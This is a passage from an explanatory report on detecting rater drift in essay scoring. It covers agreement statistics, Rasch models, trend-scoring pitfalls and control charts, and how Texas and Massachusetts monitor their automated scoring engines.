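Correction can appear to work to supervisors even when it has no effect. If a rater who normally matches the expert score on 80 percent of validity papers gets only 6 out of 10 through bad luck, the supervisor gives a warning. On the next ten papers the rater will on average get 8 right, even if the warning did nothing. A control group is needed to separate the effect of the warning from this expected improvement, so the failure of the control group in the Golden State study was a real loss.

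The other studies of feedback are not encouraging. Park reports that Wilson and Case (2000) gave raters estimates of their own severity for half-day intervals and still found significant drift between periods. The feedback helped some raters more than others. Lumley and McNamara (1995) followed raters of an English language test over three occasions, two of which included training, and differences in severity remained. Training does seem to help, since Park also cites a 1992 study in which trained raters agreed with one another more than untrained raters did. But it doesn't make raters equally severe or stop them from drifting.

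Sykes, Novaković and colleagues (2009), in *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, tested whether more feedback is better. They divided 33 experienced examiners into four groups, and each examiner marked the same 100 answers to a 30-mark English question in five daily batches of 20. Two groups received graphs showing how far their marks were from reference marks that two principal examiners had agreed on. The other two saw only where they had departed from their own usual level of severity. Within each pair, one group got feedback once and the other got it three times, always on the morning after marking.

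Repeated feedback did not produce more accurate marking than a single round, and neither kind of feedback was better than the other. With seven to nine examiners in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Every group received feedback, so the results also can't show whether even the first round helped.

Sykes and colleagues also explain that English exam boards traditionally stopped giving examiners feedback once their marking was acceptable, because the boards feared that a severe examiner would overcompensate and become lenient. For example, an examiner might be two marks too harsh for the first half of the scripts and, after feedback, one mark too generous for the rest. If the board had already planned to add two marks to every script from this examiner, the second half would end up three marks too high. Without feedback, the examiner might have stayed two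 marks too harsh throughout, and the adjustment would have worked. Sykes and colleagues cite several studies in support of this fear, including Hoskens and Wilson's, but that study's control comparison failed, so it is weak evidence that feedback itself causes overcompensation.

Results for recalibration are more encouraging, at least over a few days. Wendler and colleagues had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted at least three scoring days. They conclude that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy. This applies to experienced raters scoring familiar types of question, and the mix of good and weak essays may have differed from live scoring. Three days is also too short to show much about how a rater scores after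 a month away.

None of these studies compares a program that removes inaccurate raters with one that keeps them. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* suggests that training, qualification and monitoring had kept the differences between raters and teams small. That is plausible, but every rater in the data went through the same process, so there is no comparison group. Removing an inaccurate rater prevents further bad scores from that person, but how much it improves the whole pool depends on who the replacement is and how often the checks flag an accurate rater by mistake.

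Several common practices therefore seem to rest more on custom than on trials. One is Measured Progress's morning test, since the GRE result suggests that experienced raters may not need a daily check. Another is face-to-face training. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers had raters score 400 essays each after online or in-person training in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face ...*. They found no clear difference in the quality of the scores, and online training was considerably faster. A third is recruiting people with scoring or teaching experience, which made no difference to accuracy in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, although everyone in that program had a degree.

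Qualifying tests have somewhat better support. In the same program, some raters missed an expert score by two points on one qualifying set but passed on another. They later made about one extra one-point error in every 50 papers. But the article also cites research that found such tests generally unreliable, largely because they are short.

The evidence is clearly against letting supervisors see a rater's score before giving their own. Baird and colleagues compared the A-level raters' marks with the principal examiner's and, on different scripts, with those of supervisors who could see the rater's mark. On papers with holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgement, the typical error was 2.7 percent of the maximum mark when measured against the principal examiner's marks and 2.0 percent when measured against the supervisors'. The variance between teams also looked less than half as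 large when measured against the supervisors' marks. The raters had chosen the scripts that supervisors checked, which may explain part of the difference, but earlier experiments had also found that markers agree less when the first mark is hidden. In on-screen scoring, the software could easily hide the rater's score until the supervisor has entered one, and then show both for coaching.

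## Which statistics show drift, and which miss it?

PARCC judged its raters by the percentage of scores that matched the expert score exactly and the percentage that came within one point of it. Supervisors can easily understand these percentages, but neither distinguishes a rater who has become harsher from one who has become careless. Other common statistics miss different problems. Correlation with the expert scores, for example, doesn't change when a rater lowers every score by the same amount.

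### Six statistics on ten essays

Suppose a rater scores ten essays from 1 to 5 and later scores them again, one point lower each time.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Second score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score both times, here 0 percent. Adjacent agreement is the share whose two scores are no more than one point apart, here 100 percent. (Some reports use the term only for scores exactly one point apart.)

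Cohen's kappa adjusts exact agreement for luck. Two raters who both give mostly 3s will often match even if neither reads the essays. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_A - p_C}{1 - p_C}$$

where $p_A$ is exact agreement and $p_C$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. To find $p_C$, multiply the share of first scores by the share of second scores at each score point, then add the products. Only 2, 3 and 4 appear in both rows, so $p_C = 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.21$, and kappa is $(0 - 0.21)/(1 - 0.21) = -0.27$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

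Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also adjusts for chance, but it penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the first and second scores of essay *i*, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the two sets of scores,

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i)^2}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

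The numerator is the average squared difference between an essay's two scores, which is 1 here. The denominator is the same average if someone paired the first and second scores at random. It equals the sum of the two variances, each 1.05, and the squared difference between the mean scores, which is 1. That gives 1.05 + 1.05 + 1 = 3.1, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.1 = 0.68.

Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

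$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{n\, s_x s_y}$$

The correlation formula uses only each score's distance from the average of its set. Taking a point off every score also lowers the average by a point, so the distances stay the same and the correlation between the original and lowered scores is exactly 1.

Finally, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is the change in the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

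$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{y} - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{(s_x^2 + s_y^2)/2}} = \frac{2.5 - 3.5}{1.02} = -0.98$$

Uniform drift like this is the simplest case. In the earlier invented example, rater A took a point off four of ten essays, and rater B moved six scores one point towards the middle of the scale without changing the average. The same formulas give these results for all three cases.

| | Every score one point lower | Rater A (harsher on four) | Rater B (towards the middle) |
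|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| QWK | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SMD | −0.98 | −0.40 | 0 |

Adjacent agreement can catch a rater whose scores are far off, but it is useless here because a rater can drift by a full point on every essay without lowering it. Correlation is highest in the column where the drift is most complete. SMD gives the direction and size of the first two drifts but misses rater B's. Comparing standard deviations would catch B's drift, since B's standard deviation fell from 1.10 to 0.45.

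QWK is the hardest to interpret. It is higher for the rater who lowered every score than for rater B, and it depends on how much the essays differ in quality. When a rater lowers every score by $c$ points and the variance of the scores is $s^2$, QWK equals $2s^2/(2s^2 + c^2)$. If the ten essays' scores had twice the variance, the same one-point drift would give a QWK of 0.81 instead of 0.68.

According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), agreement statistics can't establish how inaccurate a rater is or in what way. The table supports this for the two kinds of agreement and the two kappas. A monitoring report should at least add SMD and the standard deviations. Testing organizations set limits on SMD as well as QWK when they approve scoring software. These statistics must also be calculated against fixed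 scores, such as those on validity papers, because comparing raters with each other misses any drift they share.

### How the mix of scores changes kappa

Kappa can also change when the raters haven't. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example with two possible scores, 0 and 1. A response that first got a 1 has a 90 percent chance of getting a 1 again, and a response that first got a 0 has a 60 percent chance of getting a 0 again. These probabilities describe how the raters score, and they are the same in every row below. The first row applies them to a mix in which most first scores are 0, and the other three rows are from the paper's example.

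| Share of responses whose first score was 1 | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 0.32 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |

As the share of 1s goes from 70 to 90 percent, exact agreement rises while kappa falls. From the same data, one supervisor could report that scoring had improved and another that it had got worse. Eckes warns that different agreement statistics can lead to such contradictory conclusions.

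QWK also depends on the mix of scores. In simulations of an item with three possible scores, McClellan and colleagues moved 10 or 20 percent of the rescored sample between the lowest score and the middle one. QWK generally rose when more responses had the lowest score and fell when fewer did. The odds ratio, a measure of association from epidemiology, did not depend on the mix for items with two possible scores. But it measures any association between two sets of scores, not just agreement, and it is unclear how best to extend it to longer scales. Before comparing this month's kappa with last month's, a program should therefore check that the mix of scores is similar.

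### Separating severity from quality

A rater whose average has fallen may simply have received weaker essays. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the quality of the responses and the severity of the raters together. For two neighbouring scores, $k-1$ and $k$, it assumes that

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_j - \beta_i - \beta_r - d_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a response gets the higher score instead of the lower one. On the right, $\theta_j$ is the quality of response *j*, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of task *i*, $\beta_r$ is the severity of rater *r*, and $d_k$ is a threshold for how hard it is to get from $k-1$ to $k$. (Some versions, including Uto's, multiply the right side by 1.7, which only changes the units.)

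Suppose the right side equals 0.5 for a particular essay and the step from 3 to 4. The odds of a 4 against a 3 are then $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, so when the essay gets one of these two scores, it gets the 4 about 62 percent of the time. If the rater's severity goes up by 1, the right side becomes −0.5 and the figure drops to 38 percent. Because the model uses odds rather than points, the step from 2 to 3 doesn't have to equal the step from 3 to 4.

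Analysts look for drift by adding time to the model. The simplest way is to subtract another term, $\beta_t$, for the average severity of all raters in period *t*. This can reveal a shift in the whole group but not in one rater, because every rater gets the same adjustment. The alternative is to replace $\beta_r$ with $\beta_{rt}$, a separate severity for each rater in each period. This shows both kinds of drift, but it requires 500 severity estimates for 100 raters over five days, each based on only one rater's scores from one day.

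Uto's own model reduces this problem by assuming that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's. In simulations where two raters scored each response, this cut the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where the raters' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1. Uto generated the data from the same model, so gains on real data may be smaller. Assuming gradual change is reasonable for people but less suitable for an AI judge, because a provider can replace the model overnight and the estimate could smooth away part of a sudden change in severity.

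None of these models works unless raters score some of the same essays. If raters 1 and 2 score one pile of essays, raters 3 and 4 score another, and the second pile gets lower scores, analysts can't tell from the data whether its raters are harsher or its essays are weaker. Not every pair of raters has to share essays, but a chain of shared essays has to connect them all. Raters 1 and 2 might share some essays, raters 2 and 3 some others, and so on. Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, make the general point that analysts can't estimate rater effects from data without enough connections. In practice, overlap is often thin. According to *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks*, most scoring procedures collect only one or two ratings for each performance.

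The chain also has to connect the periods. If both scores for each essay come on the same day, a day when every rater is harsh looks the same as a day of weak essays. In an experiment with real essays, Uto had ten raters score the same 134 essays over four days, each in a different random order, so an essay could be scored on different days by different raters. A large program can't have every rater score every essay, but validity papers can connect the periods if many raters score the same papers on different days.

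Some papers link raters better than others. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford and Wolfe compared sets of recorded answers that many raters scored. Links were fairly stable when the same person did well on some questions and badly on others, which made the set harder to score. They were less stable for sets of consistent quality and sets with middling scores, and least stable for low-scoring sets. Massachusetts supervisors looked for "solid" examples when choosing validity papers. Such examples may be sensible for checking whether a rater knows the rubric, but they are perhaps not the best choice for linking raters.

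### Trend scoring and its trap

In trend scoring, this year's raters rescore last year's responses. This avoids relying on raters who worked in both years to link them, since those raters' own severity may have changed in between. Analysts commonly compare each response's new and original scores with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. If scoring hasn't changed, *t* should usually be between about −2 and 2.

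Donoghue and Sgammato show that this test can find drift where there is none. Their example has 100 responses and two possible scores, 1 and 2. When someone rescores a response, it has an equal chance of getting a 1 or a 2, whatever its original score. The scoring is equally bad in all three rows of the table, which differ only in how many responses with each original score the program chose to rescore.

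| Responses chosen for rescoring | Original mean | New mean | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a score of 1, 50 with a score of 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 with a score of 1, 90 with a score of 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.83 |
| 80 with a score of 1, 20 with a score of 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −4.66 |

A positive *t* here means that the new scores are lower. The second row would therefore convince most analysts that the raters had become harsher, and the third that they had become more lenient. (The labels on the original table are the wrong way round and give the chosen numbers as the new scores. A program can fix only the original scores in advance, and the paper's description of its method confirms that it treats those as fixed.)

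The cause is regression to the mean. Some responses that originally scored 2 were partly lucky, and on average they score lower when rescored. Some that originally scored 1 were unlucky and score higher. These changes cancel out in a sample with the same mix of scores as the original administration, but in a sample with extra 2s, more scores fall than rise.

But programs have a good reason to choose a different mix. If only 3 percent of essays got the top score, a proportional sample of 200 would contain six, too few to show whether the new raters understand that score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal government's survey of American students, therefore uses a mixed sample, part proportional and part balanced across the scores. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the paired t-test gave far too many false alarms with balanced samples and generally too many with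 mixed ones.

*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that exact agreement is also misleading when the sample is balanced. Reweighting the sample to match the original mix gives both statistics the right expected value, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong. *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift* (Sgammato and Donoghue, 2017) proposed Stuart's Q for trend scoring. Stuart's Q tests whether the share of responses at each score has changed, not just the average, so with enough essays it could catch a rater like B. But it has the same problem with balanced samples.

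Developers can easily make this mistake with an AI judge, because a balanced anchor set seems like good practice. Suppose people pass 80 percent of a product's outputs. A second person would confirm 90 percent of the passes and 60 percent of the fails, and so would the judge. The judge therefore passes 80 percent of live outputs, the same as people do. The developer then builds an anchor set of 50 outputs that people passed and 50 that they failed. The judge passes 45 of the first 50 and 20 of the other 50, or 65 in all. It looks much too lenient, with a *t* of 3.1, although its pass rate on live outputs is right.

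The developer could avoid this by comparing the judge's new scores with its own earlier scores on the same anchor set, as long as those earlier scores were not used to choose the outputs. Regression to the mean then affects both sets of scores equally.

### The conditional test

For trend scoring, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a test based on the same idea. It requires responses that two raters scored in the original year, which a program with second scoring already has.

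1. Take the double-scored responses from the original year whose first score was 1, and list their second scores.
2. Take the responses in the trend sample whose first score was also 1, and list the scores that this year's raters gave them.
3. Compare the two lists with an ordinary t-test for independent groups. Both lists contain the same mix of lucky and unlucky responses, so a difference beyond chance points to a change in scoring.
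4. Do the same for every other score.
5. Combine the results into one number.

The version that worked best, $E_{\text{weighted}}$, gives more weight to scores that were common in the original year:

$$E_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

For responses with a first score of $k$, $\bar{x}_k$ is the average second score from the original year, $\bar{y}_k$ is the average score from this year, and $s_k$ is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The weight $w_k$ reflects how often raters originally gave a score of $k$. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence of drift at the usual 5 percent level. In the example with two scores, both averages are 1.5 in every comparison, so the expected result is 0 whichever responses the program chose.

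Donoghue and Sgammato tried this test on simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 responses with two to five possible scores. The false-alarm rate was set at 5 percent but averaged about 2 percent, whether the sample was balanced, proportional or mixed. The test is therefore a little too strict, and a less strict version could probably detect more drift.

The test detected changes in scoring 79 percent of the time on average, and almost every time in at least half of the conditions. But most of these changes were large. The simulated raters' standard usually moved by half or all of the standard deviation of response quality, while the human raters Park followed moved much less than the distance between two scores. With only 50 responses, detection also improved slowly as the drift grew. A program that expects small drift should sample several hundred responses and not rely on the 79 percent figure.

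Another version squares the result for each score before adding them up, so opposite changes can't cancel. This is useful when raters have become more generous to weak essays and harsher on strong ones. Its average detection rate was slightly lower, at 77 percent, and its false-alarm rate occasionally rose to about 8 percent, mostly in samples of 50. Donoghue and Sgammato also tried replacing the t-tests with Cliff's *d*, which only counts how often a score from one list is higher than a score from the other. This treats scores as ordinal and barely reduced detection, with the weighted version detecting 78 percent of the changes.

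### Control charts

Trend scoring compares scoring on two occasions. When new figures arrive every day, control charts, which factories use to monitor production, can help a supervisor decide whether the latest figure is unusual.

A Shewhart chart plots each new reading and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from the normal level. It makes no use of earlier readings. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures. To look for an increase, it uses

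$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

where $y_i$ is the latest reading's distance from the normal level in standard deviations. The chart subtracts an allowance, $k$, from every reading, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and it never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds a limit, $h$. A second sum with the signs reversed looks for decreases. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting $k$ to half the shift that matters gives the fastest detection of that shift for a given rate of false alarms.

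The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a simulated example with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The readings could represent how much harsher than normal a group of raters was on each day's validity papers. After the seventh reading, the true level rises by 1.3 standard deviations.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
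| $y_i$ | −1.96 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 2.14 | −0.95 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| $C_i$ | 0 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 2.13 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

The highest reading, 2.14, is noise from before the shift. The CUSUM rises with it and then falls back. After the shift, no reading is extreme, but all are high, and the CUSUM passes 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth since the change. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm because no reading is above 3, even in the three further readings the chapter gives.

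The next table shows the average number of readings before each chart raises an alarm. The first row, where nothing has changed, gives the average wait for a false alarm.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM charts detect small shifts much faster than Shewhart charts, which are slightly faster for large ones, so many users run both. Both will eventually raise a false alarm about a rater who hasn't changed, unlike tests designed to stay valid however often someone checks. The EWMA chart is a compromise between CUSUM and Shewhart that plots an average giving recent readings the most weight. In the run above, it raised an alarm at the tenth reading.

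Whether a shift is small depends on how many papers go into each reading. At Pearson's expected speed, a high school English rater sees about six validity papers a day. If the rater misses the expert score by a point on 20 percent of papers, equally often in each direction, the standard deviation of the daily average error is $\sqrt{0.2/6}$, or about 0.18 points. A rater who becomes 0.18 points harsher has shifted by one standard deviation, which a CUSUM takes about ten working days to detect and a Shewhart chart about 44. If 100 raters all become that much harsher, the group's daily average shifts by about ten of its standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart should detect the change on the first day.

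CUSUM charts can also help a supervisor check whether a correction worked. If the sum restarts at half the limit instead of zero, the chart detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation after about 6 readings instead of 10. False alarms are only slightly more frequent, occurring every 430 readings on average instead of every 465.

These figures assume that the supervisor knows the rater's normal level and spread, and that only the rater affects the readings. In practice, the difficulty of the validity papers also affects them. Charting each error relative to the average error that other raters make on the same paper would remove much of this variation.

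## How do testing organizations monitor automated essay scoring?

An automated scoring engine is a program that predicts the score human raters would give a response, using patterns in responses people have already scored. Once its developers fix its parameters, it gives the same essay the same score every time. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that Texas officials argue the state's engine differs from a chatbot because it doesn't "learn" from one response to the next. A fixed engine therefore can't drift by the definition used here, but its scores can still become less accurate.

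### Why a fixed engine can go wrong

One reason to monitor an engine is that students change how they write. If teachers across a state start telling students to open every essay with a quotation, the engine may score those essays badly because few essays in its training data will open that way.

The questions change as well. Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the Texas engine, builds a separate model for each question, so good results on last year's questions are only weak evidence that the engine will score this year's well. The standard human scorers use can also change, through drift or a new ruling, and the engine will keep applying the old one.

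Rescoring old essays can't reveal any of these changes, so people have to score current responses. But if the developer retrains or replaces the engine, the same essay may get a different score. Rescoring old essays does reveal this kind of change, which is drift in the strict sense. In spring 2024, Texas retrained its engine for every reading question before reporting final scores.

### Which responses go to people

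The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the state's reading and writing tests had 16 short-answer questions and 8 essay questions that season. The automated scoring engine scored all 9.69 million responses. Human raters, who couldn't see the engine's scores, also scored about 28 percent of the responses, and their scores replaced the engine's. According to an agency spokesperson quoted by Menchaca, scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many raters and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

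A random sample of about 9.6 percent of the responses went to human raters. This sample is the most useful for monitoring because it has nearly the same mix of easy and hard responses as the full set. Another 2.3 percent went to expert raters because the responses looked unusual. Some consisted largely of words missing from the engine's training data, and others were very short but had earned points.

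The remaining 16.4 percent went to people because the engine had low confidence in its score. To see where this confidence comes from, take an essay's score for conventions, which is the sum of two ratings from 0 to 2. Cambium trained one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second rater's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, as in this invented example:

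| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A total of 2 can come from 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.39. The same method gives 0.33 for a total of 3 and less for every other total. The engine would therefore report a 2, but a 3 is nearly as likely.

Another model uses patterns in these outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. The 10 percent of responses with the lowest confidence go to a person. Cambium ran the engine before and after retraining, and either version could flag a response, so the final share sent to a person was above 10 percent. Pearson used a similar method, called smart routing, for PARCC.

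Confidence routing uses human scorers' time efficiently but is poor at detecting new problems, because the confidence model was trained on past cases where the engine had matched or missed human scores. If students adopt a style that the engine overrates, its confidence may stay high, and human scorers will then see those essays only if they fall in the random sample.

The random sample sent to human scorers left out essays that the engine automatically gave a zero. These were essays of eight words or fewer, essays with at least 80 percent of their text copied from the passage or question, blank responses, refusals and a few other categories. Together they made up about 10 percent of all essays and nearly 16 percent in third grade. Most of the zeros were probably right, but if the copying detector had started to flag essays that merely quoted a lot, none of the agreement figures would have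 changed.

### The limits and where they come from

During testing, the agency received four reports a day. They covered how many responses were going to people and why, how well the engine matched human scores in the random sample, how well it matched them for each reason for human scoring, and how it did on low-confidence responses in particular. Cambium flagged a question as performing poorly if the engine crossed any of these limits:

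| Statistic | Limit for short answers | Limit for essay totals |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with human scores | No more than 5.25 percentage points below agreement between two people | None |
| QWK | No more than 0.10 below QWK between two people | At least 0.70 |
| SMD | No more than 0.15 in either direction | No more than 0.15 in either direction |

The Texas Education Agency credits the limit on exact agreement to a 2015 PARCC study of automated scoring, and the other limits to *A framework for the evaluation and use of automated scoring* by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). The minimum QWK for essay totals is fixed because each total already combines two human scores, leaving no second human total for comparison.

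Setting limits relative to human agreement accounts for questions that are hard to score, but it also lets an engine pass while scoring badly. On one fifth-grade question, two people gave the same score to only 61 percent of low-confidence answers. The engine matched the human score on 57 percent, with a QWK of 0.46, and met all three limits. Those answers got human scores anyway, but the same thing could happen in a random sample if human raters became careless, because their agreement would fall and lower the minimum the engine has to meet.

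The limits are also a poor test for change. An engine's SMD could go from 0.10 on the harsh side to 0.10 on the lenient side without crossing a limit, although its scores would have moved by a fifth of a standard deviation.

Texas had enough data to detect much smaller changes. One third-grade question, for example, had about 34,000 randomly chosen answers over 13 days of testing, or 2,600 a day. The engine and the human rater differed on about a fifth of them, mostly by one point, so the standard error of a day's average difference would be roughly $0.45/\sqrt{2600} \approx 0.009$ points. Dividing by the scores' standard deviation of 0.75 gives an SMD of about 0.012. A shift of 0.05 in SMD, a third of the limit, would be about four standard errors and would usually show up on a control chart the first day. Wang and von Davier, at the Educational Testing Service, have studied control charts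 for this purpose with e-rater, the organization's own engine.

In practice, human scores come back too slowly for this monitoring. A few days after testing closed, Cambium had usable human scores for only 29 percent of the randomly selected short answers and 17 percent of the randomly selected essays. The agency lists getting these scores sooner as a priority.

### How well the engine did

All the questions met the limits on the full random sample. On short answers, the averages across the 16 questions were:

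| | Random sample | Low-confidence responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Exact agreement, engine and person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| QWK, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| QWK, engine and person | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Confidence routing worked, since the engine was much worse at scoring the responses it passed to people. Many of these responses were hard for anyone to score, since people also agreed less on them.

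In the random sample, the engine agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it judges better than a person. Each person's score contains random error. An engine trained on thousands of human scores averages out much of that error, but it keeps any error that the raters share.

Essay scores were less precise. The engine's total for each trait exactly matched the human total on 49 to 61 percent of essays, depending on the question, and differed by two or more points on 7 to 13 percent. QWK was still between 0.81 and 0.92 because essays varied widely in quality.

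Some component models also had larger errors than the totals did. For conventions on the seventh-grade essay, human raters averaged about 0.97, while the two models averaged 0.90 and 1.15. The second model had an SMD of 0.23, well over the limit, but the SMD of the total was only 0.07 because the first model scored slightly low and offset part of the error. If a later update fixed only the first model, the total would become less accurate.

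One result deserves more doubt than the agency gives it. On a tenth-grade short-answer question, the engine matched human scores 77 percent of the time in a test sample that Cambium had held back from training. That was 7.1 points below the rate at which human scorers agreed with each other, which exceeded the limit. On the full random sample, the gap was 4.6 points, within the limit. But Cambium had used about a quarter of the answers in that sample to build the engine, and an engine usually does better on answers it was trained on. Even on the full sample, the gap exceeded the limit for boys (5.5 points) and for students still learning English (5.8 points).

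### What happens if the human raters have drifted

Before testing began, Cambium trained the engine on field-test responses from earlier years. The responses for all eight essays came from spring 2022, so they were two years old. After testing closed, Cambium retrained every model on human scores from the random sample and used the new models to rescore all the responses, except that any response with a human score kept it.

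This way, the new models reflect how students wrote in the actual test, and the same version of the engine scores every student, no matter when they took it. The training data were not ideal, though. They came from the first responses to get human scores, and most were responses on which two raters had agreed, so the engine had fewer borderline cases to learn from. For the tenth-grade essay, Cambium had only 2,515 responses for training and testing together.

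A more serious problem is that the engine learns whatever standard the raters are using when it is trained. Suppose the raters as a group become 0.2 points harsher on a trait with a standard deviation of 1. The original engine still applies the old standard, so its SMD against the human scores is 0.2, which crosses the limit. According to The Austin Chronicle, the Texas agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected responses if an engine doesn't match human scoring well enough. In this example, the retrained engine would match the raters and the SMD would return to about zero. But the harsher standard, which had affected only the 28 percent of responses that people scored, would now affect all of them.

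Agreement figures can't show whether an engine has learned its raters' drift, because they compare the engine with the same raters whose scores it was trained on. Detecting the drift requires scores from before it began. Pearson provided some protection by requiring PARCC's engine to match expert scores on validity papers at least as well as human raters did. An engine trained on harsh raters' scores would give these papers too many low scores.

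But this rule is also relative. If raters used to match the experts on 77 percent of validity papers and now match them on 68 percent, an engine that has copied the raters' new standard needs only 68 percent to pass. PARCC required each rater to match at least 65 percent, which limited how far the minimum could fall. A fixed minimum for the engine, or a comparison with its own earlier results on the same papers, would catch more drift.

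Texas could also test this directly by having Cambium score the 2022 field-test essays with the retrained engine and compare the results with the scores that raters gave in 2022. If the new scores are lower on average, either the raters' standard has become stricter or the new engine doesn't work well on older essays. Having current raters score a few hundred of the same essays would help show which. This comparison is ordinary trend scoring with the engine as an extra rater, and it should happen before a retrained engine replaces the old one.

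How much this matters depends on how much the raters' scoring shifts. Most group shifts that researchers have measured in human scoring are small, and two weeks of testing leave little time for a large one. The bigger risk is that scoring changes slowly over several years because each new engine is trained on the latest raters' scores and nobody compares it with the first engine.

### Failures in live testing

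In December 2023, when Texas first used its scoring engine, the number of students who received zeros on writing questions rose sharply. Menchaca reports that critics blamed the engine, while the agency pointed to other causes, including the many students retaking the test. Either explanation is consistent with the rise, but comparing engine and human scores on the same randomly chosen essays could settle the dispute.

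The Massachusetts error of 2025 was more clearly a fault in the scoring system. A temporary technical problem led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). They came from 145 districts, with only one or two students in each on average. A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some preliminary scores looked wrong. When a district official reread three essays, two scores were off by one and two points, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The testing contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays, checked random batches of others, and resolved the problem by early August.

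The state's average scores would not have revealed this error, because even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the average across 750,000 would have fallen by only about 0.01. Human checks should have been more likely to catch it. Kang says in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* that people look at 10 percent of the essays. If they choose them at random, about 140 of the wrongly scored essays would have been among the 75,000 they read. But 140 extra disagreements would have lowered exact agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a summary report.

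A program could catch a fault like this by checking individual scores as well as averages. An essay that gets a zero from the engine and a six from a person should trigger an immediate review, and several such essays from the same day or batch would suggest a technical fault. Relying on teachers to report errors is much less safe, partly because they mostly report scores that seem too low. If the engine had given sixes to essays that deserved zeros, schools would have had little reason to complain.

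Expert review has also found errors. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 students in September 2026, after content experts rescored "text entry" questions in an annual review. The agency told The Texas Tribune that its essay engine had not scored any of these responses, so the episode is not evidence against the engine. But it affected far more students than the Massachusetts fault, and it shows that simpler kinds of scoring also need checking.

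### What rescoring requests can show

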